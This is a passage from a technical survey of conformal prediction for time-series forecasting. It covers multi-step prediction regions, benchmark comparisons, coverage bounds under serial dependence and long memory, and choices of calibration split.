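With K = 1 this is ordinary path coverage. *JANET* suggests that K = 3, which allows two misses, might suit a 24-step forecast of the economy. In the example above, K = 2 uses the second-largest scaled error from each path. The seventh smallest of these is 1.3, so the region shrinks to ±13, ±26 and ±39.

The guarantee does not control where the misses fall. A region that allows one miss can meet its target even if that miss always comes at the evening peak, the hour that matters most. For a series with several variables, *JANET* takes the K-th largest error over all variables and steps together, so a miss in one variable at one step counts toward the number allowed.

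### Copulas

A copula describes the actual dependence between horizons, whereas the Bonferroni correction allows for the worst possible dependence. To obtain the copula, we replace each error with its rank among the errors at the same horizon, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. The copula C(u₁, …, u_H) is the probability that all H fractions are at or below the levels u₁, …, u_H. If the horizons are independent, it is the product of the levels. For any dependence, it is at least 1 − (1 − u₁) − … − (1 − u_H), and Bonferroni sets the levels so that this lower bound equals 1 − α. If errors move together, the copula is larger than the bound, so lower levels, and therefore narrower intervals, are enough to reach 1 − α.

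CopulaCPTS, the method of *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, uses two calibration sets to find these levels. The first gives the distribution of errors at each horizon, which is used to convert errors into fractions and back. The second shows how the fractions vary together within a path. The method finds the levels with the smallest sum that keep at least a share 1 − α of the paths in the second set below them at every horizon, counting one extra path at infinity, and converts these levels back into errors. In the paper's tests on five datasets, with a target of 90%, coverage was between 90.0% and 91.3%. An earlier copula method that used the same data for both steps covered between 86.9% and 90.8%. For the paths of vehicles over the next three seconds, the CopulaCPTS regions had an average area of 126.8, compared with 396.9 for Bonferroni, which covered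 98.8%.

The paper also claims a finite-sample guarantee, but its proof has a gap. The proof assumes that the new path is equally likely to hold any rank among the second-set paths. That ranking requires a single number for each path, but here each path has a list of H fractions. The search also fits H separate levels to the same paths that should test them. For example, suppose the second set holds one path, H = 2, the errors are independent and the target is 50%. The search sets the two limits at that path's own errors, so a new path falls below both with probability ½ × ½ = 25%.

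If the level is the same at every horizon, each path has a single score, its largest fraction, so the rank argument applies. This is the largest-error method with ranks from the first set in place of scales. The paper tested a version of this kind, and it did nearly as well as varying the levels. Its regions were larger on three datasets and smaller on two, and its coverage was between 90.2% and 92.9%.

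### Boxes and ellipsoids

All of these regions are boxes when each step has one value, with a separate interval for each horizon. An ellipsoid can follow the dependence between horizons more closely. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance,

S = √((y − ŷ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − ŷ)),

where y and ŷ are the whole path and its forecast, and the matrix Σ describes how the errors vary together. The region contains every path with S ≤ q. Li, Koa and Huang (2026), in *SPACE*, a method for a single stream of data, compute Σ from the forecaster's own sample paths, and the dimensions can be variables, horizons or both. If errors at 3 p.m. and 4 p.m. usually have the same sign, the ellipsoid excludes a path that is far above the forecast at three and far below it at four, even when a box would accept both values.

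The ellipsoid can't be read one hour at a time, because whether a load of 18,000 megawatts at 4 p.m. is inside depends on the load in all the other hours. With a box, *JANET* points out, the user can follow the outcomes as they arrive and notice a miss immediately. One can enclose the ellipsoid in a box, but that loses the advantage of smaller volume. For 24 independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the 90% ellipsoid is a ball of radius 5.76. It has the same volume as a box of ±2.22 at every hour, whereas the smallest 90% box is ±2.85. The box that encloses the ball, however, is ±5.76 at every hour, twice as wide as Bonferroni's.

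Published results therefore depend on how researchers measure size. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026), ellipsoids had smaller median volumes than Bonferroni boxes in four simulated settings with H = 3 and H = 10. In one of the settings with H = 3, the boxes covered 91.6% of paths overall but only 68% and 69% in two of the three regions of the data that the simulation tracked separately. The ellipsoid method kept coverage more even, but it also gave nearby calibration cases more weight, so the shape alone does not explain the improvement. The copula paper converted a ball over the whole path into an area for each step. For its particle simulations, the paper lists that area as 7.21 at both noise levels, compared with 4.50 for CopulaCPTS with high noise and 1.08 with low noise. The repeated 7.21 looks like a copying error, so at most one of these comparisons is reliable.

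### Tests on independent sequences

*JANET* compares the box methods on two simulations of moving particles, which differ in noise level, and on the UK COVID-19 data. The particle forecasts cover 24 steps in two dimensions, and the COVID-19 forecasts cover ten days. It tests each method with two forecasters, a recurrent network (RNN) and an encoder–decoder network (ED). The target coverage is 90%, and each cell gives coverage followed by size.

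| Method | Particles, low noise | Particles, high noise | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.4%, 0.08 | 43.4%, 0.13 | 0.0%, 156 |
| Bonferroni, RNN | 95.2%, 0.12 | 95.6%, 0.25 | 92.5%, 921 |
| Bonferroni, ED | 98.8%, 0.20 | 92.4%, 0.26 | 87.5%, 691 |
| CopulaCPTS, RNN | 89.6%, 0.16 | 90.4%, 0.57 | 85.0%, 655 |
| CopulaCPTS, ED | 85.6%, 0.30 | 86.4%, 0.52 | 78.75%, 520 |
| CAFHT, RNN | 93.3%, 0.10 | 86.6%, 0.19 | 92.5%, 742 |
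| CAFHT, ED | 94.6%, 0.22 | 93.0%, 0.22 | 92.5%, 610 |
| JANET, RNN | 85.8%, 0.09 | 89.8%, 0.17 | 88.75%, 682 |
| JANET, ED | 90.6%, 0.20 | 87.6%, 0.20 | 87.5%, 538 |
| JANET, K = 3, RNN | 87.0%, 0.04 | 89.0%, 0.10 | 91.25%, 468 |
| JANET, K = 3, ED | 90.6%, 0.05 | 87.8%, 0.13 | 90.0%, 361 |

Monte Carlo dropout switches off parts of the network at random and uses the spread of the resulting forecasts. It has no calibration step and fails badly. CAFHT is a conformal method that adapts its intervals along each path. For K = 3, a region covers a path if at most two of the path's values lie outside it.

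CopulaCPTS falls short of 90% coverage in five of its six tests, and by more than 11 points in the worst. JANET with K = 1 also falls short in five of six, but by at most 4.2 points. On the COVID-19 data, chance can account for JANET's shortfall. All the coverage figures there are multiples of 1.25%, which fits a test set of 80 regions. JANET's 87.5% would then be 70 regions instead of the expected 72. Its 85.8% on the low-noise particles is harder to attribute to chance. *JANET* follows the settings of the CopulaCPTS experiments, which used 2,250 calibration paths and 500 test paths. With those numbers, the standard deviation of measured coverage is about 1.5 points, so the result is nearly three standard deviations below the 90% that the method should in theory reach on average.

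The sizes are easiest to compare on the COVID-19 data, where every region is a set of intervals. JANET's intervals are 26% narrower than Bonferroni's with the recurrent network and 22% narrower with the encoder–decoder. Allowing two misses narrows them by about another third. On the particle data, CopulaCPTS appears to give larger regions than Bonferroni, contrary to what its paper found. However, *JANET* describes the figures as "widths/areas", and CopulaCPTS uses discs where JANET uses a separate interval for each coordinate, so the sizes may not be comparable.

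In the radio-channel tests by Rezaei and colleagues, each future state is a matrix. For every method, each region is a ball around the predicted matrix, and size is the average radius over the 20 steps.

| Method | Path coverage | Average radius |
|---|---|---|
| Each horizon separately | 71.0% | 10.73 |
| Largest error, no scaling | 88.2% | 19.52 |
| Largest excess over a profile of typical errors | 90.3% | 14.30 |
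| Bonferroni | 96.8% | 20.00 |
| CopulaCPTS | 89.2% | 14.87 |
| TRACE-CRC | 93.3% | 13.64 |

Accounting for how errors grow with the horizon reduced the radius by more than a quarter compared with using the unscaled largest error. The paper's own method, TRACE-CRC, goes further. It uses 30 of the 300 calibration paths to estimate how errors grow with the horizon and to fit a simple model that predicts which paths will be difficult. It uses another 40 to set separate thresholds for easy and difficult paths. It then uses the remaining 230 to choose a common multiplier for all the radii, taking the smallest of 27 candidates that passes a statistical test of whether more than 10% of paths would fall outside the region.

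With probability at least 90% over the calibration data, the rule chosen by this test misses no more than 10% of future paths. Split conformal prediction keeps the miss rate to 10% only on average over possible calibration sets. To pass the test with 230 paths, a multiplier must miss clearly fewer than 10% of them, which helps explain why TRACE-CRC covered 93.3%. The unscaled largest error could cover only 88.2% because the split conformal guarantee holds on average, not for every calibration set. All the methods used one fixed division into 300 calibration and 700 test paths. With samples of that size, measured coverage varies by about two percentage points from one division to another, so a result 1.8 points below the target is not evidence against the method.

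## How much coverage serial dependence costs

When the calibration scores and the new score come from one long series, neighbouring scores usually resemble each other. An ordinary split conformal interval for the next value, built from the last m scores, can then miss with probability greater than α, even if the series is stationary.

A hypothetical forecaster of hourly load has normal errors, with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts in calm weather and 400 in storms. Storms last two days on average and take up 5% of all hours. The calibration data are the 720 hours of the last thirty days, which were all calm, and a storm began an hour ago. Calibrating on these hours gives a 90% interval of about ±164 megawatts, which covers the load in a stormy hour with probability 32%. If the hours were exchangeable, stormy ones would be scattered through the record, and 720 calibration hours would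 almost always include some of them.

Conversely, a calibration block that contains a long storm gives intervals that are too wide for the calm hours after it. Marginal coverage averages over both cases, and much of the error cancels. If m + 1 hours have distinct scores, an hour picked at random from them has one of the k smallest scores with probability k/(m + 1), however the scores depend on one another. The new hour differs from a random one only in that it always comes last, so all its neighbours lie on one side, and a storm that has just begun has contributed few scores to the calibration set.

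In the earlier example of three successive autoregression values, this effect of position raised the miss rate from 33% to 37%. The effect is much larger with ten values and a coefficient close to 1, because the values then behave like a random walk. The last value exceeds the other nine with probability 18.5% instead of 10%, while the fifth and sixth are each the largest with probability 6.7%.

### Mixing and a square-root bound

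The loss depends on how quickly the dependence fades with distance. Mixing coefficients measure this using the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if some event is certain under one and impossible under the other. The beta-mixing coefficient β(τ) is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the parts of the series before and after a gap of τ values and the distribution they would have if they were independent, maximized over all positions of the gap. In the storm example, β(τ) is 0.095 × 0.978^(τ+1), which halves every 31 hours.

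Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, proved that the unmodified procedure loses little coverage when these coefficients fall quickly enough. Their argument does not use ranks:

1. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of calibration scores below any given threshold is within ε of the true probability of a score below it. The calibrated threshold is then at least the true 1 − α − ε quantile, except with probability δ.
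2. For dependent scores, cut the calibration set into blocks of equal length and keep every other block. The gaps make the kept blocks nearly independent, and the mixing coefficient bounds the error of treating them as exactly independent. Standard inequalities for independent data then give ε, with the number of blocks in place of the number of scores.
3. The new case lies at least m steps after the training data, so it behaves almost like a case that is independent of the forecaster. A further mixing coefficient, ε′, bounds the difference.

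Coverage is then at least 1 − α − ε − δ − ε′. The blocks appear only in the proof, so the user does not have to choose their length. Barber and Pananjady summarise the coverage loss, up to logarithmic factors, as the smallest value over τ of √(τ/m) + 2β(τ). If dependence is negligible beyond a mixing time t, this is of order √(t/m).

The square root makes the bound loose even without dependence. For 500 independent scores, the bound still allows a coverage loss of about 8 percentage points at the best choice of δ, although the true loss is zero. The proof finds how far an unlucky calibration set can lower the threshold and subtracts that much from the coverage of every set, so the higher coverage from lucky sets never offsets the lower coverage from unlucky ones. Unlike a rank argument, this approach also shows that, with high probability, coverage over a long test stretch is close to 1 −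 α.

In simulations, the loss of coverage was much smaller. The published version, *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2024), used autoregressions Yₜ = λYₜ₋₁ + εₜ and forecast each value from the previous 11 with boosted trees, a neural network or a random forest. Each run had 1,000 training values, 500 calibration values and one test value. With a target of 90%, coverage over 10,000 runs stayed above 89% for λ up to 0.99 and fell substantially only at 0.999 and above. At λ = 0.999, the correlation between values takes 693 steps to halve, so the 500 calibration values are all strongly correlated and carry little independent information.

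### The switch coefficient

Barber and Pananjady sharpened the bound by asking how much the order of two stretches matters. Take the m + 1 scores, including the new one. Delete τ consecutive scores so that a first stretch and a last stretch of k scores remain. Then make a second list with stretches of the same two lengths, but with the stretch from the end of the series placed first and the stretch of k scores from its beginning placed last. For ten scores with k = 3 and τ = 5, the two lists are

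(S₁, S₂, S₈, S₉, S₁₀) and (S₉, S₁₀, S₁, S₂, S₃).

Both hold two consecutive scores followed by three consecutive scores. In the first list the pair came earlier in time, and in the second the triple did. The first list ends with the new score and the second with Sₖ. The switch coefficient Ψₖ,τ is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists, and Ψ̄_τ is its average over k from 1 to m + 1. (If k is too large for two separate stretches, each list is a single run of m + 1 − τ consecutive scores, and in a stationary series the two runs have the same distribution.)

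For a forecaster trained on separate data, Barber and Pananjady prove that

P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α − min over τ of { τ/(m + 1) + Ψ̄_τ }.

A larger τ widens the gap between the stretches, which usually lowers Ψ̄_τ, but each deleted score reduces the guaranteed coverage by 1/(m + 1). If the scores are exchangeable, every switch coefficient is zero, so τ = 0 gives the ordinary guarantee.

The proof works because deleting a few scores barely moves a quantile. With m = 500 and α = 0.1, the rule uses the 451st smallest calibration score. The interval therefore covers exactly when at least 50 of the other 500 scores are larger than the new one (ignoring ties). Take τ = 10:

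1. Delete ten scores from the list. If at least 50 of the remaining scores exceed the new one, at least 50 did so before the deletion. Coverage is therefore at least as probable as the event that the last entry of the first shortened list has 50 larger entries.
2. Replace the first shortened list by the second. The probability of the event changes by at most Ψₖ,₁₀, and the event now concerns Sₖ instead of the new score.
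3. If Sₖ has at least 60 larger scores in the full list, it still has at least 50 after any ten deletions.
4. Average over k. In any list of 501 distinct scores, exactly 441 have at least 60 larger scores. Coverage is therefore at least 441/501 − Ψ̄₁₀, or 88.0% minus the average switch coefficient.

Step 4 is the earlier observation about an hour picked at random. The switch coefficient accounts for the coverage lost by moving the new score from the end of the list to a random position.

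### What the bound gives for particular series

For a stationary series, Ψₖ,τ is at most 2β(τ). This is because replacing the two stretches of each list with independent stretches changes the list's distribution by at most β(τ), and independent stretches of a stationary series have the same joint distribution in either order. When the score at each time depends only on the data at that time, the coverage loss is therefore at most the minimum over τ of τ/(m + 1) + 2β(τ). This bound has the same form as the earlier one, but with τ/m instead of the square root of τ/m. Small switch coefficients do not imply small mixing coefficients, since exchangeable scores with a shared random mean have switch coefficients of zero but mixing coefficients that do not decay to zero.

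Barber and Pananjady's example is a moving average, in which each error is the sum of the latest t + 1 independent normal shocks. With t = 10, neighbouring errors share ten of their eleven shocks and have correlation 0.91, but errors more than ten steps apart are independent. Deleting ten scores removes all dependence between the stretches on either side, so β(10) = 0. With 500 calibration scores, the coverage loss is at most 10/501, or 2.0 percentage points. The square-root rate would give √(10/500), or 14 points, before constants and logarithms. Quadrupling the number of scores cuts the new bound to about a quarter, but the old rate only to a half. When Barber and Pananjady simulated the process, with a million runs per setting, the loss looked proportional to t/m.

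In the storm example, thirty days of hourly scores give a possible coverage loss of 13 points, with the minimum at τ = 49. A full year of scores reduces the possible loss to 2.4 points. Thirty days is much longer than a two-day storm but shorter than the 38 days of calm that separate storms on average.

Three further results extend the bound.

**Forecasters with memory.** If a forecaster uses the previous L observations, scores up to L steps further apart become linked, so the coverage loss is at most (τ + L)/(m + 1) + 2β(τ), minimised over τ. With the moving average of order 10, a 24-step memory and 500 scores, this bound is 34/501, or 6.8 percentage points. That figure is for the worst-case forecaster. The bound based on the scores' own switch coefficients is smaller when the forecaster captures the dependence, and it is zero for the earlier example in which an autoregression is forecast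 as 0.9 times its last value.

**Forecasters trained on the same series.** If the training block comes immediately before the calibration block, the first calibration scores are also related to the forecaster. The proof then drops the first τ* scores as well, and the loss is at most

(τ + ατ* + L)/(m − τ* + 1) + 2β(τ) + 2β(τ*),

minimised over both τ and τ*. For the moving average with no memory, this raises the possible loss from 2.0 to 2.2 points.

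If no two scores are equal, the bound on how far coverage can fall below 1 − α also limits how far it can rise above k/(m + 1). In the moving-average example, coverage lies between 88.0% and 92.0%, so serial dependence can make intervals too wide as well as too narrow.

Actual losses can be far below these limits. Oliveira and colleagues also simulated a two-state chain, observed with a little noise, that repeats its current state with a fixed probability. When that probability is 0.9, the mixing coefficient is 0.8^(τ+1)/2. For the simulation's 500 calibration values and 11-step memory, Barber and Pananjady's formula then allows a loss of up to 8.4 points. The simulated loss was less than 1 point, and coverage fell below 88% only when the repeat probability exceeded 0.999.

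Barber and Pananjady also show that no bound based on these quantities can be much smaller in general. For any number c between 0 and 1, they construct a stationary series for which the minimum of τ/(m + 1) + 2β(τ) is at most c and coverage is at most (1 − c/4)(1 − α). Their bound is therefore tight up to a factor of (1 − α)/4, which is 0.225 for 90% intervals. For these intervals with c = 0.1, the bound limits the loss of coverage to at most 10 percentage points, and the constructed series loses at least 2.25.

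In their construction, the scores are independent draws with probability 1 − c/4. With probability c/4, they climb by one step at each time, so the new score is the largest and the interval misses. The climb restarts from the bottom after a huge number of steps, which keeps the series stationary. The dependence never fades, however long the gap. The construction therefore shows that the mixing term cannot shrink by more than a constant factor, but it does not show that a short-memory series loses t/m of coverage. The moving-average simulation provides the evidence for that loss.

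### A harmless series with no mixing

Mixing can fail in series whose dependence does no damage to coverage. Zhai and colleagues give the example

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁/2 + Bₜ,

where Bₜ is 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin. Written in binary, Wₜ has the latest toss before the point and all the earlier tosses after it, the most recent first. Each step moves the digits one place to the right and puts a new toss in front. The values are uniform between 0 and 2, and the correlation halves with each step. After ten steps, the starting value contributes less than 0.002 to the current one.

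Anyone who knows W₁₀ exactly can still recover W₀ by deleting the first ten digits. Given the past, W₁₀ can take only 1,024 values, while its overall distribution is continuous, so the total variation distance is 1, as it is at every other lag. The switch coefficients are also 1 whenever there are two separate stretches to swap, because one can tell from the digits whether the second stretch really continues the first. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the bounds of Oliveira and colleagues and of Barber and Pananjady are both vacuous here. For 90% intervals, the switch-coefficient bound allows coverage of zero once there are more than ten scores.

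Total variation distance takes every event into account, including events that depend on the fiftieth binary digit, but coverage depends only on which scores are larger than others. Rounding fixes the problem in this example. Truncating the values after ten binary places changes them by less than 0.001 and makes values more than ten steps apart independent. Barber and Pananjady's bound then applies to the rounded scores. With 500 of them, the original interval widened by 0.002 on each side has at least 88.0% coverage. Rounding does not help with long memory, where the dependence lies in the leading digits.

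### Measuring dependence by changing one shock

Zhai and colleagues replace mixing with the functional dependence measure, which Wei Biao Wu introduced in 2005. It treats the series as the output of a system driven by independent random shocks, Zₜ = G(…, εₜ₋₁, εₜ). Replace the shock at time 0 by a fresh independent draw, keep all the other shocks, and compute the series again as Z*. The measure at lag j is the typical size of the change j steps later,

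δ_q(j) = (E|Zⱼ − Zⱼ*|^q)^(1/q).

For the coin-toss series, changing one toss changes the value j steps later by at most 2⁻ʲ, so the measure falls to zero geometrically. For a weighted sum of past shocks with weights aⱼ, the measure is proportional to |aⱼ|. A modeller can therefore often calculate it directly from the model's equations, which is seldom possible for mixing coefficients.

Coverage depends on whether scores fall below a threshold, so the theorems use a version of the measure for that event. Let ω(j) be the typical change, for the worst threshold, in the probability that the score j steps ahead falls below it, after averaging over the shocks in between. There are three assumptions:

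- ω(j) falls at least as fast as j^(−γ) for some γ > 1/2.
- The scores have a density near the threshold that is neither zero nor unbounded.
- The fitted forecast band approaches the true conditional quantiles as the training block grows.

The third assumption is restrictive because split conformal prediction works with any forecaster when the data are exchangeable. Zhai and colleagues relax it by proving the same coverage result for a forecaster that converges to some other limit, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship.

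Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the band fitted on n training cases is within e of the true quantiles. The coverage theorem then states that

|P(Y ∈ C) − (1 − α)| ≤ 2Λe + ξ + Cρₘ^(2/3),

where Λ bounds the density of the scores near the threshold and C is a constant. The calibration term ρₘ is m^(−1/2) if γ > 1 and m^(1/2−γ) if γ is between 1/2 and 1. The power 2/3 comes from a compromise in the proof. A window of half-width w around the true threshold adds an error proportional to w, and the calibrated threshold leaves the window with probability of order ρₘ²/w². The two are equal when w is of order ρₘ^(2/3). If the next score has a bounded density given the past, the window is unnecessary and the term is simply of order ρₘ.

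A companion theorem on width shows that the expected difference between the calibrated interval and the ideal one, whose ends are the true conditional quantiles, is at most four times the average error of the fitted band plus a multiple of ρₘ. Zhai and colleagues believe this is the first result to give rates for both coverage and width in dependent data. The older bounds concern only coverage.

These theorems cover more series, but their constant C depends on features of the series that a user does not know, so they give a rate of convergence rather than a figure such as 88.0%. Their rate is also slower where both approaches apply, since m^(−1/2) falls more slowly than t/m. For a series with short memory in the mixing sense, Barber and Pananjady's bound is better.

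In their first simulation study, Zhai and colleagues put any serial dependence in the errors, where the forecaster could not remove it. The outcome was a quadratic function of a covariate plus an error whose size also varied with the covariate, and the covariates were independent over time. The errors were independent in one setting and followed an autoregression with coefficient 0.9 in another. In the other two, they came from the coin-toss series and a long-memory process. The training and calibration blocks had equal sizes, from 128 to 4,096, and each setting had 1,000 runs.

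Coverage was between 88.8% and 91.2% in every setting, for a target of 90%. The width results varied more. The table gives the exponent p from fitting the average width error to m^(−p) over the four largest block sizes, for intervals built from two estimated quantiles and for intervals with a single width around an estimated median.

| Errors | Two quantiles | Median and one width |
|---|---|---|
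| Independent | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Autoregression, 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Coin-toss series | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Long memory | 0.51 | 0.29 |

With ordinary dependence, the error in width falls about as fast as with independent errors. With long memory, the simpler intervals need about eleven times as much data to halve that error, instead of four times. The theory gives a rate of 0.3 for both methods in that setting, so the error of the two-quantile intervals fell faster than the theory required.

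### Long memory

A series has long memory if its autocorrelations fall so slowly that their sum is infinite. The second study used Gaussian series in which the weight on a shock j steps back falls like j^(−b), with b between 1/2 and 1, so the correlation at lag h falls like h^(1−2b). At b = 0.6, the correlation is 0.67 between neighbouring values and still 0.17 between values 1,000 steps apart. Such series are not mixing, so neither of the earlier bounds applies to them.

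Long memory occurs in practice. Zhai and colleagues estimated the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a series with short memory and larger for one with long memory, for the errors of the New York load forecasts. They had 264 series of errors, one for each hour of the day in the state as a whole and in each of ten areas within it. All the estimates exceeded 0.5, and the median was 0.749, which corresponds to b of about 0.75.

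In the second study, the forecast was the average of the training block, and the score was the absolute distance from it. An average converges slowly under long memory. At b = 0.6 its mean squared error fell like n^(−0.21), so halving it would take about 27 times as much data. The width of the calibrated interval was less affected than this suggests, because an error in the centre changes it only slightly. If the centre is off by 0.2 standard deviations, the correct half-width of a 90% interval rises only from 1.645 to 1.678 standard deviations, or 2%, because the interval gains nearly as many outcomes on one side as it loses on the other.

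Zhai and colleagues prove for this model that the average error in width is at most a constant times E(μ̂ − μ)² + rₘ, where μ̂ is the estimated centre and μ the true one. The calibration term rₘ is m^(−(2b−1)) for b below 3/4 and m^(−1/2) above it, with an extra logarithmic factor at exactly 3/4. The coverage error is at most of the same order. Their general theorem would give only m^(−0.1) at b = 0.6 and m^(−0.4) at b = 0.9. In simulations, the width error fell as about m^(−0.20) and m^(−0.54), close to the rates in the model-specific bound. At b = 0.9, calibration is about as efficient as with independent errors. At b = 0.6, halving the width error takes about 32 times as much data.

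The improvement depends on symmetry. With shocks from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric but not normal, the simulations gave the same pattern. With skewed shocks, the width error at b = 0.75 and b = 0.9 fell more slowly, close to the rate in the general theorem. At b = 0.6, the faster rate survived at the sizes tested, because strong memory adds up so many shocks that the series is nearly normal again. Load errors are often skewed, since a heatwave can push demand far above the forecast, so a user should not count on the faster rate. (Zhai and colleagues' third study, on the sizes of the two blocks, belongs to a later section.)

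### Coverage once the storm has begun

The coverage bounds above apply to an average over possible histories, and coverage on a particular day can be much lower, as the storm example shows. With an unlimited calibration set, the threshold settles at about 181 megawatts. The interval then covers exactly 90% of all hours, but 93% of the calm ones and 35% of the stormy ones. A one-hour-ahead forecast made in the middle of a storm has a coverage probability of about 36%, because the storm will probably continue. More calibration data cannot raise this figure, since the threshold is already correct for the average hour.

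Oliveira and colleagues prove that a partial remedy works under mixing. The user defines a class of recent histories in advance, such as hours that follow a stormy hour, and takes the quantile only from calibration cases in that class. Coverage within the class is then close to 1 − α. The class has to be common enough to supply many scores, and the guarantee holds only on average across the class.

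They tested this on minute-by-minute prices from 2021, with a coverage target of 90%. The classes included minutes that followed ten minutes of unusually variable returns. The table shows coverage in those volatile minutes by the number of calibration minutes before selection.

| Series | 500 minutes | 1,000 minutes | 5,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro–dollar rate | 87.6% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Brent crude futures | 87.1% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
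| S&P 500 futures | 88.9% | 88.8% | 89.5% |

Part of the shortfall at 500 minutes may come from the quantile rule, which leaves out the "+ 1" for the new case. If only 50 of the 500 minutes qualified as volatile, that rule would give coverage of 45/51, or 88.2%, even with exchangeable scores. With 5,000 minutes, coverage is within a percentage point of the target in all three series.

None of these results protects against drift. The mixing-coefficient bounds and Zhai and colleagues' theorems assume a stationary series. Oliveira and colleagues also give a version for changing distributions, which further reduces the guaranteed coverage by the total variation distance between the distribution of the new case and that of a calibration case picked at random. That distance can be as large as 1, and the user cannot compute it from the calibration set because it depends on the distribution of a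 case that has not yet occurred.

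## Where to place the calibration block

The coverage bounds for a single series assume that the training data come first, the calibration data next and the new value last. In practice, users divide a series in several ways, and each way measures the forecaster's errors on a different task. The calibrated interval has the right width only if that task is close to the one the forecaster will perform.

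| Split | Layout | What the errors imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random draw sends each time point to training or calibration | Filling in a missing value when the values around it are known |
| Interleaved | Blocks of training and calibration data alternate | Filling in a missing stretch |
| Chronological | One calibration block follows the training data | Forecasting with a model that nobody refits |
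| Rolling origins | At each past origin, the user refits the forecaster on the data then available and records its errors | Forecasting with a model that the user refits as data arrive |

### Random points and interleaved blocks

Take a random walk, Zₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + εₜ, whose steps are independent and normal with variance 1. Suppose a random split puts Zₜ in the calibration set and both its neighbours in the training set. A forecaster that can use both neighbours does best to predict their average. Its error is

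Zₜ − (Zₜ₋₁ + Zₜ₊₁)/2 = (εₜ − εₜ₊₁)/2,

which has variance 1/2. Calibrating on such errors gives a 90% interval of ±1.16. After the end of the series there is no right-hand neighbour, so the best forecast of the next value is the last one, and its error has variance 1. The interval then covers the next value about 75% of the time. Ten steps ahead, the error has variance 10 and coverage is about 29%.

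If half of the points are used for calibration, some of their neighbours are also missing from the training data, and the interval widens to about ±1.49. The interval still covers the next value only about 86% of the time and the value ten steps ahead about 36% of the time.

Interleaved blocks reduce the problem without removing it. If the calibration block is 24 hours long and training data resume after it, the error variance averages 4.3 over the block, compared with 12.5 for a real forecast of the next 24 hours. The difference is largest in the last hour, which has a training value right after it. The error variance there is 0.96, while it is 24 for a real forecast.

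These figures apply to forecasters that can use values on both sides of a gap. Smoothing methods do this by design. A decision tree with the date among its inputs does much the same, because it predicts a missing hour from training hours with nearly the same date. Whole paths leak even more easily. If a random split assigns forecast origins for 24-hour paths, a calibration path can share 23 of its 24 values with the training path that starts an hour later. The two forecasts also have almost identical inputs, so a flexible forecaster can reproduce the values it was trained on.

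In an experiment on real electricity data, Lin and colleagues got intervals about 14% narrower when they split the days at random than when they split them by date. If the errors were normally distributed, narrowing a 90% interval by that much would lower its coverage to about 84%.

### When order can be ignored

The random walk gives a different result if the forecaster can use only past values, because the error of predicting Zₜ by Zₜ₋₁ is εₜ whichever time points are in the training set. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, build on this to defend ordinary K-fold cross-validation, which divides the cases into K groups and predicts each group with a model fitted to the others. They show that it is valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. The errors are uncorrelated, for example,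 when the model includes a more suitable model as a special case.

In an autoregression, each case consists of a value and the few values before it, so a calibration value reappears among the inputs of later training cases. If the model has captured all the dependence, the errors of those training cases are unrelated to the calibration error, and fitting them gives the model no information about it. If the model has missed some dependence, neighbouring errors are correlated, and a flexible model that fits the noise in a training case also fits part of the noise in a neighbouring calibration case.

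A 2016 post on R-bloggers, *cross validation for time series*, extends the argument to any model whose predictors are lagged values of the response, which includes many machine-learning methods. The post introduces a function for this in the R package forecast. Caceres and Hyndman's documentation, *CVar {forecast}*, describes a choice between random and blocked folds and a Ljung–Box test, which checks whether the errors are autocorrelated. A user who wants to ignore order should at least run such a test. The test will not detect a forecaster that uses the date as an input, and uncorrelated past errors do not rule out future drift.

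Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series*, choose calibration days at random when forecasting each day's pair of supply and demand curves in the Italian market for stored gas. Each curve gives a price for every quantity. For each forecast, they draw 43 of 82 earlier days at random for training and calibrate on the other 39. The bands contained both curves in full on 75.5% of 184 days, against a target of 75%.

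They also note that their split can place a calibration day before a training day whose inputs include the calibration day's curves. This may make the calibration score smaller than the score of a truly new day. A chronological split removes this discrepancy. The leak was probably small in their application because the forecaster has little capacity to memorise. It has only two coefficients at each point of a curve, one for the curve eight days earlier and one for a recent price.

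Their simulations are consistent with this. With a random split and a target of 75%, coverage was between 72.9% and 76.5% in all 139 combinations of design, forecaster and calibration scheme, although many of the forecasters were misspecified. For single curves and series of at most 50 observations, coverage was 74.9% to 75.6% with the correctly specified forecaster and 72.9% to 74.2% with most of the others. These shortfalls are small, and the simulations do not establish whether leakage caused them.

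Random splits have weaker theoretical support than chronological ones. The mixing bounds of Oliveira and colleagues cover a chronological split with any forecaster, however poor. Diquigiovanni and colleagues prove a bound for random splits, but it requires the fitted scores to be close to those of an ideal forecaster. They verify its conditions for a correctly specified autoregression with normal noise, but the resulting bound on coverage error is below 100% only with more than 15,625 training observations. For practical sample sizes, the case for a random split therefore depends on simulations and on the forecaster being simple and limited to past values.

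### One calibration block or many origins

With a chronological split, one fitted forecaster produces all the scores, as the rank argument requires. However, the calibration errors come from the first m steps after training, and the new forecast comes later, when the forecaster is more out of date. If the forecaster misses a steady trend, so that its errors grow throughout the calibration block, the new error will exceed all the earlier ones and the interval will not contain the true value.

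Moving both blocks forward limits this ageing. In online sequential split conformal prediction, the training observations are consecutive and come before the calibration set. At each step, the user adds the newest observation, drops the oldest and refits. Wisniewski and colleagues used a sequential split of this kind in 2020 to forecast market makers' positions. Margaux Zaffran and colleagues adopted it in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022), which applies conformal methods to simulated series and French electricity prices. According to *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices* (2024), the method performed well in their experiments but has no theoretical guarantee when the data are not exchangeable.

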